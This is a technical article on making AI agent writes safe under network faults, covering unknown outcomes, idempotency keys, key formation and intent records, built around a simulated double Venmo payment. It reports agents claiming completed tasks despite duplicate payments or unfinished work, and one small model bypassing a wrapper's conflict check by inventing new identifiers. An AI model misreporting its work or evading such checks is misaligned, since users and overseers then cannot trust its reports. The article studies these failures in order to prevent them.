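# Designing AI agent operations for ordinary error: safe repetition, uncertain outcomes and stopping in time

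## Why an agent can act correctly and still do harm

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands to other software, using each response to choose the next command. Each command is a tool call. Some tool calls are reads, which only fetch information, such as a list of past payments. Others are writes, which change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance. The harness is the software that passes the model's tool calls to other services, keeps records and may retry a failed call. Most tool calls cross a network, and networks sometimes lose, delay or repeat messages. An agent can therefore lose track of what its writes have done, even with no attacker and no ill intent in the model. If it then guesses wrong, a brief fault can lead it to make the same payment twice.

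*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes such a case. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to send $200 on the payment app Venmo to each of the user's eight coworkers and then email them. The test ran in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which no real money moves. The researchers planted one fault. The first payment, to a coworker named Alex, went through, but the service then returned a server error (code 500) that did not indicate whether the payment had succeeded.

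In one run, the agent responded to the error by reading its payments to Alex, found the $200, and moved on to the other seven coworkers. In another run, it started the payments over, beginning with Alex, without checking whether he had already been paid. Alex received $400. The extra $200 emptied the Venmo balance, and the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven checks that AppWorld applies to the finished task. Those checks cover who received money and whether each payment was for $200, so they miss a second $200 payment to someone already on the list.

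The agent receives the same error whether it occurs before or after the payment takes effect, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the duplicate payment. Checking the payment list would have saved the user $200, but paying again would have been right if the first payment hadn't taken effect. Stopping to report the problem does no harm if Alex has been paid, but otherwise leaves him without his money. Lia and Dipta conclude that a read-back, meaning a read made to find out whether an earlier write took effect, is the only policy that is right in both cases.

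That is true in their two cases, where the service has either completed the payment or rolled it back by the time the error reaches the agent. But if the payment is still waiting in a queue, the agent reads the list, finds nothing for Alex, and sends the $200 again. When the original payment goes through a minute later, Alex has $400, even though the agent took the same steps as in the careful run.

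### What may have happened to the request

An outcome is unknown to an agent when it cannot tell from the response whether its write took effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a sandbox of six simulated services to study agents in this position, and distinguished five outcome states that describe what may have happened to a request, regardless of what the agent sees. The table applies these states to the payments errand.

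| Outcome state | What the service did | What the agent receives in Li's sandbox | The payments errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Never executed the request | A timeout or a server error | Alex has nothing |
| Committed | Executed it, but the reply went missing or was misleading | A timeout or a server error | Alex has $200 |
| Late | Has not executed it yet, but will | A timeout | Alex has nothing now and $200 later |
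| Partial | Executed some of a batch | A timeout | If one call carried all eight payments, four coworkers have their money |
| Duplicated | Executed it twice | An ordinary success | Alex has $400 |

The late state is caused by a late commit, a write that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it. The duplicated state is caused by redelivery, when the network or a queue delivers one request to the service more than once. Redelivery is hard to notice because it produces no error. The agent sent one payment and received one success, so it has no particular reason to check the list of payments, and if it did, the duplicate payment would already have gone through.

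Li defines this ambiguity precisely. Two outcome states *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for a response *o* if the response is equally likely under both, P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), and if every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. The absent, committed and late states are observation-equivalent for a timeout. The condition on reads explains why some of these states are easier to tell apart than others. An agent can distinguish a committed payment from an absent one as soon as the payment appears in the list, but no read can distinguish a late payment from an absent one until the late payment commits.

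An agent cannot choose its action according to the outcome state, because it does not know that state. It can gather evidence by reading, waiting or asking a person, or it can choose an action that is safe under every state that fits what it has seen. Li also checked that the sandbox does not accidentally reveal the outcome. In pairs of trials that differed only in whether the timed-out write had committed, agents took the same first step after the timeout 87% of the time. Two runs of the same trial agreed 82% of the time, so the hidden difference had no visible influence on what the agents did.

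Many errors leave no doubt about whether a write happened. In Li's sandbox, if the service rejects a request because the agent has sent too many or has misnamed a field, it has not executed the write. The agent can wait or correct the field, then send the request again. An agent designed to treat every error as an unknown outcome will check and stop far more often than it needs to. Those precautions are worthwhile after timeouts and bare server errors, which don't show whether the write happened.

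### Why the sender cannot tell a lost request from a lost reply

When no reply arrives, either the request was lost before reaching the service, or the service carried it out and the reply was lost. The sender can't tell which happened. Dahlin's University of Texas lecture notes, *2-phase commit*, approach this difficulty through the two generals problem, a thought experiment from the 1970s.

Two generals on separate mountains will win if they attack at the same time and lose otherwise. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes eleven o'clock. The other agrees, but cannot be sure that the answer arrived or that the first general will march. If the first general sends a confirmation, the first general cannot be sure that it arrived, and so has the same doubt about whether the second will march.

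No number of further messages removes this doubt. Suppose some exchange did guarantee agreement, and take the shortest such exchange. The general who sends its last message cannot tell whether it arrives, so he will attack in either case. For the guarantee to hold, the other general must then attack even if the message never reaches him. The last message was therefore unnecessary. A shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The doubt remains even if every messenger gets through.

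The result rules out only a guarantee of coordinated action over a link that can lose any message. A payment doesn't require the agent and the payment service to act at the same moment; Alex only has to receive $200 once. Dahlin's notes describe an easier goal of this kind, in which the sender attaches an identifier to its message and repeats the message until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver can use the identifiers to filter out repeats. Repetition can work if the receiver does this, but the sender still cannot tell from silence alone which message was lost.

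Programmers met the same limit with remote procedure calls, which were meant to make a call to another computer look like a call within a single program. Birrell and Nelson built a version at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and their 1984 paper, *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, describes where the resemblance ended. If a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once, but if it ended in an exception, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

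Even this limited guarantee depended on every call carrying an identifier with a sequence number. The server kept a table of the last number from each caller and discarded any packet whose number was not higher, so a retransmitted packet did not cause a second execution. The design also put no time limit on a call. The caller kept waiting as long as the server's machine answered its periodic probes. If a harness instead gives up after, say, thirty seconds, a healthy but slow service is enough to produce an unknown outcome.

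### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) explains call semantics as what the client can assume about how many times a remote procedure ran. There are three standard versions.

Under at-most-once semantics, an operation happens once or not at all. Under at-least-once semantics, the client keeps sending the request until it gets a response, so the operation happens, possibly several times. This is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, as with setting an alarm to seven o'clock. Sending $200 is not idempotent. For Alex, at-most-once means $0 or $200, and at-least-once means $200 or some multiple of it. Everybody wants exactly-once semantics, which RPI's course notes *Calling semantics, continued* describe as easy to deal with but very hard to get over a network, since the server may crash.

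Agents often fail to meet the conditions for these guarantees. At-least-once delivery holds only if the sender never gives up, but agents run out of steps or time, or report a failure and move on. Dahlin writes that once machines can crash or give up, the receiver may have received a message zero times, once, or many times. An agent that tries three times against a service with no filter for repeats, and then reports failure, has neither guarantee, so Alex could have received anything from nothing to $600.

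The useful target for an agent's designer is an exactly-once effect, meaning that the intended change happens exactly once, however many requests the agent or the network sends. Li applies this standard strictly, counting a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent notices and refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. This seems right to us as users of bank accounts, and the Venmo case supports it, since the agent had already charged the user's card by the time anyone could ask Alex for the money back.

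### What changes when the caller is a language model

Ordinary client software faces the same problems, but a programmer has usually decided in advance what happens after a timeout and written code that does the same thing every time. With an agent, the model makes that choice again at each error. Its choices differed between the two Venmo runs, even though the model, instruction and fault were the same.

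A model may reissue a request after reading an error, but the network library or the harness may also resend it. Li points out that retries in the harness happen below the model, where it can't see them. Suppose the service pays Alex but the reply is lost. If the harness resends the request, the service pays him again before the model has received any response. The model then receives an ordinary success, so even one that always checks after an error would not check here.

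Conventional retry code resends a stored request, but a model writes the request again and may change the payment note or make up a new identifier. A service that looks for exact repeats will then treat it as a new payment. This does happen, but there is little evidence that it is common. Li found only two retries in which the agent had changed the identifier, both of which produced a duplicate, against 432 in which it kept the original.

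The risk from forgetting is even harder to estimate. A model works from the text it is given, and on a long task a harness may shorten or summarise the earlier steps to make room. If the record of Alex's payment is lost, the agent may pay him again even without a network fault. Li's tasks are short to medium in length and do not test this, so the risk is plausible but has not yet been measured.

The evidence is better for the last difference, that the agent reports on its own work. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 trials produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of those the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look further. Across 16 models, Lia and Dipta found that agents claimed success on unfinished work, or claimed actions they had never taken, in 27.4% of runs with no planted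 hazard and 39.8% of runs with a failed write. The second figure may be too low for our purposes, because a run that pays everyone, but pays Alex twice, can still count as finished work.

### Three questions for the designer

Before the agent sends its first $200, somebody has to decide whether it may repeat a payment. That depends on the tool contract, which is what the service guarantees about a call: whether repeats are harmless, how the caller can check the result, and how late the call may take effect. If the service recognises repeats by an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the write, the agent can resend the payment under the same key without first working out which outcome state the first attempt is in.

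If the service offers nothing of the kind, the agent has to check whether the payment happened. It can tell from the list of payments only if the list is up to date and the original request can no longer take effect. The designer needs to know that both conditions hold before relying on this check.

Sometimes neither route is open, and the agent has to decide whether to stop. On the payments errand, it might hold back any second payment to Alex until the user has checked the account. It might also hold back the other seven payments, which are not in doubt but draw on the same balance. Holding back all of them protects the user's card, but it keeps seven people waiting for money that the agent could probably have sent safely.

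## Making a write safe to repeat

Before writing any recovery logic, a designer should list the agent's actions and record, for each one, whether repeating it does harm, whether and how soon a read shows the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how much a single call can change.

Li gave every tool in the sandbox a record of this kind, with the function for reading the result back, the visibility lag (the time between a write taking effect and reads showing it) and an action that could compensate for the write. The agents never saw these records, but recovery code in the harness could use them. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a similar record from a commercial system with 85 tools. It separates ordinary writes from "commits", which are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing content to every store in a chain. The system also raises a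 call's risk level by one step if the call affects more than ten records, and by another if nobody can undo it. For an agent that sends money, a threshold in dollars would make more sense than one in records.

The table below fills in the inventory for the payments errand, assuming the payment service has no idempotency keys and shows completed payments immediately. The email row uses the two-minute lag of the mail service in Li's sandbox.

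| Action | Is a repeat harmless? | When does a read show the result? | Can anyone undo it? | Most that one call can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List past payments | Yes | No result to look for | Nothing to undo | Nothing |
| Send $200 to one coworker | No, it pays again | As soon as the payment commits | Only if the coworker sends the money back | $200, from the balance or the user's card |
| Pay all eight in one call, if the service allows it | No, it may pay all eight again | As soon as each payment commits | Only if eight people send the money back | $1,600 |
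| Email one coworker | No, it sends a second email | About two minutes after sending | No | One inbox |

An email is harder to take back than a payment, but a second email does almost no harm, so the designer should spend most of their effort on the payment. The table also shows a reason to avoid the batch call. Eight separate payments mean eight chances of a timeout, but each timeout puts only $200 in doubt, and no single call can stop halfway through the list.

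### Four ways to make a repeat harmless

The simplest way to make a write safe to repeat is to state the value wanted instead of a change to it. Setting a counter to 5 twice leaves it at 5, while adding 1 twice adds 2. HTTP, the protocol for requests on the web, makes a similar distinction. Its PUT and DELETE methods are idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, while POST and PATCH are not (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*).

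Setting a target value prevents double counting, but a delayed request can still overwrite a newer change. Suppose the agent sets a spending limit to $1,600, gets a timeout, and sets it again. The user then lowers the limit to $1,000. If the first request was only delayed, it can arrive now and put the limit back to $1,600. Setting a target value suits values that nobody else is likely to change in the meantime. It doesn't suit payments, because a transfer adds to the amount paid instead of setting the total. For it to work, the service would have to accept an instruction such as "make the total paid to Alex for this errand $200".

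If the action creates something, the caller can choose its name in advance. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which services offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes an example in which a tool creates a shopping basket and the server chooses and returns its name. If that reply is lost, the agent never learns the name, and repeating the request creates a second basket. If the agent had chosen the name, the second request would have collided with the first. The agent could also have inferred from the collision that its first attempt had worked, as long as nobody else uses the same names. The protection ends if someone deletes the basket between the two attempts, because the name is then free again.

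A conditional write takes effect only if the record is still at the version the caller last read. Suppose a shared expense record is at version 7, and the agent asks the service to add $200 if the version is still 7. The first execution moves the record to version 8. Any other copy of the request still specifies version 7, so the service rejects it, even if it arrives an hour late. The condition should test a version number that only goes up. Testing the amount ("only if the total is still $600") is weaker, because the total could later return to $600 and let an old request through.

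If the write is refused, the agent can't tell whether its own first attempt or somebody else's edit changed the version, so it has to read the record and look for its $200. Delayed copies of the write can't invalidate this check, because they can't take effect once the record has passed version 7. If other people have edited the record since, the agent may need the record's history as well as its current contents.

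Payments and emails rarely fit any of these forms because they have no value to set and often no name or version that the caller controls. An idempotency key solves this by giving the request its own identity. It is the strongest of the four remedies because it works for any kind of write, but it also requires the most work from the service, which has to store and check the keys.

All four remedies put the protection in the interface between caller and service, so it doesn't depend on the caller guessing correctly. Li cites Pat Helland's *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (2012), among others, for this principle.

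### What the service does with a key

Suppose a request to pay Alex $200 arrives with a key that the service has not seen before. The service should record the key and move the money in one database transaction, which makes either both changes or neither. If the service instead moves the money first and crashes before recording the key, a repeated request pays Alex again. If it records the key first and crashes before moving the money, it finds the key when the request is repeated and does nothing, so Alex never gets paid.

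AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, Amazon's cloud guidance for agent builders, sets out a simpler routine. The software looks up the key, returns the earlier result if the operation succeeded, and otherwise runs the operation and records the result. AWS recommends conditional writes for the records, so that two parallel retries can't both create one. But if the software follows exactly that order, both retries can look up the key, find nothing and run the operation before either records a result. The conditional write then blocks the second record, but only after Alex has received $400. To prevent this, the software needs to claim the key with a conditional write before it runs the operation.

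The service can't use a single transaction if the money moves in another company's system. It has to claim the key, pass a key on to the other system, as AWS also advises, and complete its own record when the answer comes back. If no answer comes back, the service, like the agent, doesn't know the outcome but can safely repeat the request with the same key.

When a repeat arrives after the first request has finished, the service returns the stored result and does nothing else. Stripe, a payments company whose keys served as Li's model, marks such a replay with a response header, according to its *Advanced error handling* documentation. A harness should pass that header on to the model, because it shows that an earlier attempt had already run.

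The service also has to handle a request that reuses a key with different content, say $250 for Alex instead of $200. Returning the stored result would wrongly indicate that $250 had been sent, and executing the new request would break the guarantee of one execution per key. Jena and colleagues propose that the service reject the request with error code 422. To detect the change, it can keep a fingerprint of the original request, such as a checksum of the whole content or of selected fields.

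The choice of fields to include in the fingerprint matters when a language model writes the requests, because the model may reword a payment note when it retries. If the fingerprint covers every field, that change causes a rejection. The rejection itself is harmless, but the agent may respond by making up a new key and paying Alex twice. Stripe tells callers to confirm that the original operation neither succeeded nor is still running before they send a corrected version under a new key.

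Finally, a repeat can arrive while the first request is still running. The service has no result to return yet, and running the request again would duplicate it. Stripe and the draft by Jena and colleagues use error code 409, "conflict", for this case. The caller should wait, then send the same request again with the same key. An agent could easily mistake this error for a failed payment, when the payment is still in progress.

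### Why a key works in all five outcome states

Li proves that keys are sufficient for an exactly-once effect if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The caller resends the request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives.

For the proof, let *n* be the number of executions that have an effect. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including delayed copies and copies that the network made, so *n* ≤ 1. The caller keeps sending until it receives an acknowledgement, so *n* ≥ 1. Therefore, *n* = 1.

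If the first request to pay Alex was lost, the repeat pays him. If the first request paid him but the reply was lost, the repeat returns the stored success. If the first request is late, whichever copy arrives first pays him and the other does nothing. This is the case in which a careful agent checked the payment list and still paid him twice. If a batch stopped after four coworkers, the repeat starts with the fifth. If the network delivered the request twice, the service ignores the second copy.

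In the last case, the first attempt must already include the key, because the agent sees no error and won't send another. A design that attaches keys only to retries doesn't protect against redelivery or a first request that arrives late.

The proof also assumes that the service stores the key for as long as any copy of the request may still arrive, and that the caller keeps retrying. If the agent gives up early, Alex has either nothing or $200, and somebody can sort it out later, but if the service deletes the key too soon, he may have $400.

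Resuming a batch is probably the hardest condition for a service to meet. In its developer page *Idempotency*, the work-management platform monday.com suggests avoiding this condition by giving each record in a batch import its own key. After an interruption, the caller can send every record again, and the service skips those it has already stored.

### How long real services remember a key

Published contracts differ on how long a key lasts and on what happens to errors.

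| Contract | How long a key lasts | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, API v1 | At least 24 hours | Stores any error that occurs after execution begins, including code 500, and returns it to repeats |
| Stripe, API v2 | 30 days | Tries to finish failed or partly failed work when a repeat arrives |
| monday.com, *Idempotency* | 30 minutes | Frees the key after an error status, so a repeat runs again |
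| AWS guidance | Long enough for the expected retries; no period given | Returns a stored result only if the operation succeeded |
| Jena and colleagues, draft standard | The service chooses and must publish its policy | Leaves most errors to the service's documentation |

In the fault from the Venmo runs, the payment went through but the service returned a server error. Under the rules of Stripe's API v1, an agent that repeated the request with the same key would get the same error every time. Alex would have his $200 and would not be paid twice, but the agent still wouldn't know that he had been paid. The second half of Li's proof fails here because the acknowledgement never comes. Stripe tells callers to treat a 500 error as indeterminate and to find out what happened by looking up the payment or reading Stripe's event notifications.

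Under monday.com's rules, a request that ends in an error frees its key, so a repeat runs as a new request. If the first request took effect and the service didn't undo it before returning the error, the repeat creates a duplicate even though the agent used its key correctly. monday.com recommends keys for retries after server errors, but its page contains no assurance that a request that ended in an error had no effect. A designer should ask for that assurance, or test for it, before relying on a key after an error.

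Stripe's API v2 handles the case best. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, repeating a request does not redo an operation that succeeded. If the operation failed, Stripe tries to complete it and returns an updated response, or an error explaining why it can't. This comes close to the conditions in Li's proof, although Stripe's "when possible" is a weaker promise than the proof requires.

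monday.com's interface can return a success code with error messages inside the response. It stores such a response and replays it for the full 30 minutes, so an agent that retries under the same key after a temporary problem will keep getting the old error during that time. The service stores nothing if the response is empty or larger than one megabyte, or if the user has exceeded a storage budget. In those cases, the key does not prevent a repeated request from running again.

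No finished standard settles these differences. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, announced the working group's first draft in July 2021 (IETF, *I-D Action*, 2021). The version that Jena and Dalal (2025) wrote was due to expire in April 2026, and the current one followed only on 22 October 2026. It is still a working-group draft and will expire on 25 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The group has not settled how a service should answer a plain repeat. Under the new text, the response should be "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", but the list of changes marks that wording as open for discussion.

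Many companies already use keys, but in different forms. Jena and colleagues list Stripe and Adyen among those that use a header called Idempotency-Key, while PayPal uses a different header and Square puts the key in the request body. They also warn that a client can't assume that an unfamiliar service will respect the key. A service that doesn't recognise the header may ignore it and execute every copy of the request, and the agent would see nothing unusual.

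### When approval takes longer than the key lasts

An agent is more likely than ordinary retry code to retry after a key's retention period has ended, because it sometimes has to wait for a person. Suppose the agent sends Alex's payment at noon on Friday, through a service with the rules of Stripe's API v1. The payment goes through, but the request times out. The harness requires the user's approval for a second attempt, and the user is away until noon on Sunday. After the user approves, the agent sends the same request with the same key. If the service has deleted the key, it treats the request as new and pays Alex a second time, for a total of $400.

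The agent followed the usual rule about keys, and the user approved the repeat. The fault would also be hard to catch in testing, because Stripe promises to keep a key for at least 24 hours but may keep it longer. Repeating the write after two days could therefore be harmless in a test and still cost $200 later.

To prevent this, the harness can store the time of the first attempt with the key and refuse to resend once the retention period has passed. Stripe advises callers not to retry after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. They should look up the payment and, if they can't establish what happened, contact Stripe before repeating it. Stripe also recommends that callers put their own identifier in the metadata of anything they create. The identifier stays with the payment after the key is gone, so the payment is easier to find.

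The approval came at the wrong point. On Friday afternoon, repeating the request under the same key could not have paid Alex twice, so the agent did not need to ask anyone. Before sending the first request, the harness should have asked the user whether to pay Alex at all. The user could then have taken two days to answer without any risk to the key, because its retention period would not have begun. Stripe's 30-day window in API v2 would also have covered this wait, but even with a longer window, the harness has to track when the key expires.

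### The Model Context Protocol's hints

The inventory would be easier to fill in if each tool came with these facts, and MCP partly provides them by letting a server attach hints to a tool. The project's maintainers explain the hints in a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The read-only hint means the tool changes nothing. The destructive hint means its changes may destroy something, not only add to what is there. The idempotent hint means a client can safely call the tool again with the same arguments. A fourth hint covers whether the tool interacts with outside systems.

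By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, may be destructive and is not safe to repeat. Many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The hints are advisory because the protocol doesn't check them against what a tool does. A developer may mark a tool as idempotent by mistake, or change the tool later and forget to update the hint. Clients must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the maintainers first discussed hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. They compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give a hint. For real guarantees, the maintainers advise developers to use deterministic controls, meaning code that enforces a rule every time.

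Even an accurate hint can mislead a designer. A payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a developer could accurately mark the payment tool as non-destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then let the agent spend the user's entire balance without asking. The idempotent hint is also too coarse for a tool that relies on keys. If the key is one of the arguments and the service keeps it for 24 hours, the hint may be false after that. The hint can't specify a retention period or how soon a read will show the result, so the designer still has to get those from the service's documentation.

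The latest revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, doesn't change the hints, but it does change what happens when a connection breaks. In earlier versions, a client could resume an interrupted stream of responses and collect the messages it had missed. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a broken stream now loses the request in progress, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new request ID. This probably means only that a client that still wants an answer can't get it from the old request, though read literally it requires the client to repeat a payment without checking whether the first one went through. Under either reading, the request ID changes with each attempt, so it can't serve as an idempotency key.

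The server may also have finished the work by the time the connection breaks. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation, stop as soon as practical and send no further messages about that request. If the server had already paid Alex, the agent would have to find out some other way.

The revision also gives tools a new way to request input from the user in the middle of a call. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains, the server returns a request for input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A payment tool should therefore request input before it moves any money. If it pays first, the second call can pay again unless the server links it to the first. To make that link, the server can include state with its request for the client to send back.

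For slow operations, an official extension called Tasks lets the server immediately return a handle that the client can use to check progress. A payment that takes two minutes then no longer has to end in a timeout. But the reply containing the handle may be lost, and the client can't recover the handle by listing its tasks because the redesign removed that command.

None of these changes adds a standard place for an idempotency key. The US National Security Agency also wrote in May 2026 guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", as quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*. A tool's developer can still add a key as an ordinary argument, but somebody then has to make sure that the key is the same on every attempt to pay Alex and different for each of the other seven coworkers.

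## Giving each intended action one identity and one layer that retries it

A payment service can't determine whether two similar requests to pay Alex are for one payment or two, so the caller makes that decision when it creates the idempotency key.

Two cases make good tests of a method. In the first, the agent tries to pay Alex $200 at 11:59:50, gets a timeout and tries again at 12:00:20. Between attempts, the model changes the payment note from "team dinner" to "your share of the dinner". Alex should receive only one payment. In the second, the user owes Alex $200 for the dinner and another $200 for a hotel room, so Alex should receive two payments.

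### Three ways to form a key

AWS recommends deriving the key from the content of the request. The software hashes the workflow ID, the task type and the request body into a short code that is always the same for the same input. The half-minute delay doesn't change the key, because the time is not part of the input. But the new note changes the request body and therefore the key, so Alex gets $400.

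Leaving the note out of the hash fixes that but can make two separate payments look the same. In the commercial system of Pan and Hou, each tool lists the fields that form its key, and a second call with the same key within 24 hours (by default) gets the stored result of the first. If the fields are the recipient and the amount, the reworded retry is harmless, but the hotel payment has the same key as the dinner payment. The tool returns the stored success, the agent counts both debts as settled, and Alex is $200 short. (A service that compares the full content of requests would return a visible error instead.) The model changed the note by accident, but the note is also the only field that distinguishes the two debts, so no choice of fields both blocks the reworded retry and lets the hotel payment through.

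Amazon's own engineers have made the same objection to identifying a request by its content. *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, an Amazon article quoted in readers' annotations on Hypothesis, points out that a caller may want two identical servers, and prefers a unique identifier supplied by the caller. AWS's formula for agents partly avoids this problem because the workflow ID distinguishes this month's errand from next month's. Two identical payments within one errand still get the same key. The workflow ID also has to stay the same after a restart, or every key changes.

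Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, add a time window to the content:

*k* = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket)

They don't specify the length of the bucket. Suppose each bucket lasts an hour and starts on the hour. The retry at 12:00:20 falls into a new bucket, gets a new key and pays Alex again, even if the model doesn't change the note. If attempts start at random times, the chance that a retry crosses a boundary is the gap between attempts divided by the length of the bucket. For a 30-second gap, that is 50% with a one-minute bucket and about 0.8% with a one-hour bucket. A longer bucket makes this rarer but also extends the time during which the service blocks a second payment that the user wants.

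The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues built receives one key and uses it for both the original call and its retry, so the boundary does no harm while the wrapper is running. The boundary can do harm when something computes the key again, for instance after a crash, or when the model reissues the payment after the wrapper has reported failure.

The remaining method identifies each payment by its place in the plan, regardless of content or time. Before the first attempt, the harness gives each intended payment a place and a key that belongs to that place. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) labels a step "run-42/step-9", and a second attempt at that step must send the same key as the first. The dinner and the hotel room are separate entries in the plan, so they have separate keys even if their requests are otherwise identical.

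| How the caller forms the key | Retry after the hour changes | Retry with a reworded note | Two debts of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, including the note | Alex gets $200 | Alex gets $400 | Both paid, if the notes differ |
| Content, without the note | Alex gets $200 | Alex gets $200 | Second payment suppressed |
| Content without the note, plus a one-hour window | Alex gets $400 if software recomputes the key | Alex gets $200 within the hour | Second payment suppressed within the hour |
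| Place in the plan, fixed before the first attempt | Alex gets $200 | Alex gets $200 | Both paid |

A service that checks content may reject a reworded request that reuses the old key. The harness should therefore store the original request and resend it, regardless of what the model has since written.

Recorded agent runs give some evidence of how content keys would perform. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 30 cases from AppWorld, the simulation used in the Venmo case, in which an agent's code failed partway through and the agent's recovery did harm. Of the 132 harmful writes in those recoveries, 100 exactly repeated an earlier successful call, apart from login details, so a content key would have caught them. A looser key that kept only target objects, quantities and amounts would have caught 118. The difference came mostly from one task, in which an agent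 created copies of the same address under new names. The looser key caught those copies because it ignored the name and the street, so it would also have treated any two new addresses as the same one.

The same keys would have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required, spread over 30 episodes. For example, after an agent emptied a shopping cart and the shop rejected its order, the agent had to add the same product again, and a content key would have suppressed that addition. Trofimov and Novikov based this analysis on recordings, mostly of shopping tasks, and an agent might have changed course after a suppressed call. The keys would have caught every harmful write in only 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. They don't seem a good default for payments, because they can break required actions in roughly twice as many episodes as they fully protect.

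### When the plan itself changes

A place in the plan is a good identity only while the plan keeps its shape. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, deal with agents that write their plans as programs, and that rewrite the program when it fails. Each call to a paid service gets the identity

ι = (σ, π, ω)

where σ is the position of the call in the structure of the program, π is the branch number if calls run in parallel, and ω counts how many times that call has already run in that branch. If the payments errand is a loop with a single payment call, Alex's payment has ω = 0, the next coworker's has ω = 1, and so on. Comments, line breaks and reworded notes don't affect any of the three.

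Suppose the program crashes, fetches the list of coworkers again and gets it in a different order, so that ω = 0 now refers to someone other than Alex. If the software checks only the identity, it returns the stored success for Alex's payment and never pays the other person. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by storing a digest of each request's content and stopping the run if a known identity appears with different content.

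The opposite error is giving an old action a new identity. In one of the repairs that Jiang and colleagues collected, a model tidied its program by moving an image-generation call into a helper function. The calls kept their order and content, but σ changed, which gave the image call a new identity. The program would therefore have bought images that the user had already paid for. A check that compares the new program with the completed calls rejected the repair before anything ran. Jiang and colleagues prove that no identity computed locally from a call can both survive such a move and never confuse two different calls. They chose to stop when a call moves, which sometimes halts the program unnecessarily but spends no money.

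Their design worked well within that limit. Twenty-two repairs that passed the check reused the results of 258 completed calls without duplicating any. In a live test with six parallel image calls, recovering from a failure brought the total to seven paid calls instead of twelve.

The payments errand is simpler to handle because the user has said at the outset who should get what. The harness can write a list with one row for each intended payment, holding the recipient, the amount, the purpose and a key. The payment for Alex's dinner keeps the same row whatever order the agent works in. The key can be random, since the harness stores it and never has to compute it again. AWS's warning against random identifiers applies to those that software generates when it retries.

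### Who decides that two calls are the same action

Something still has to match each tool call to its row. Trofimov and Novikov found little benefit in a pilot that relied on the model, which writes the calls, to do this. They required a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to label every write with an operation identifier, and replayed 17 failed runs up to the point of failure. There were 6 harmful recoveries without the labels, 5 when a wrapper enforced them, and 7 when the wrapper also blocked attempts to bypass it. The model kept giving new identifiers to old work. In a variant where the researchers supplied correct identifiers for the earlier calls, the wrapper reported three conflicts over completed work, and the model got past each one by making up another identifier.

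This test used one small model with one prompt, and the differences are within noise. The stronger models in Li's study almost always kept a key once they had sent one. Even so, Trofimov and Novikov conclude that protection should not rest on model-supplied identifiers alone, and Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies when it repeats the action.

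To pin a key, the harness has to recognise a repeated request, and doing so by comparing content brings back all the problems of content keys. A stricter payment tool can avoid the comparison by accepting a row number instead of a recipient and an amount. The model submits "payment 1", and the harness sends the stored request with the stored key. To send Alex a payment that isn't on the list, the model has to request a new row, which the harness can refuse while the outcome of an earlier payment to Alex is unknown.

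The row can also prevent duplicate payments that idempotency keys miss. After a timeout from one payment app, an agent might try another, where the first app's key has no effect. If the row identifies the debt rather than a payment through one app, the harness can block that second attempt too. None of these studies tested such an interface, and it suits errands with a known list of actions better than open-ended work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes more generally that no controlled result has shown that one idempotency design makes agents reliable across different kinds of work.

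Recording each payment as a row with its own key doesn't correct mistakes in the list itself. If the model lists Alex twice for the same dinner, both payments go out because they have different keys. A designer should therefore have the user confirm the list before the first payment, while no payment's outcome is in doubt.

### Writing the intent down before sending

If the harness keeps the list in memory and crashes, it loses the keys at the moment they matter. It needs an intent record, a durable entry, written before the call, that states what the agent is about to do and under which key. The procedure has four steps:

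1. Write the row, the key, the exact request and the time to durable storage, and wait for confirmation that the entry is safe.
2. Send the request.
3. Store the result in the same record.
4. After a restart, look for intents without results, and treat each one as an unknown outcome.

If the harness crashes before step 1 finishes, it hasn't sent anything and can start again. If it crashes between steps 1 and 2, Alex hasn't received his $200, but if it crashes between steps 2 and 3, he may have. The record looks the same in the last two cases, so the harness must not assume that an unfinished intent means the payment failed or succeeded. If the key is still valid, the harness resends the stored request. Otherwise, it has to check whether the payment happened, or stop.

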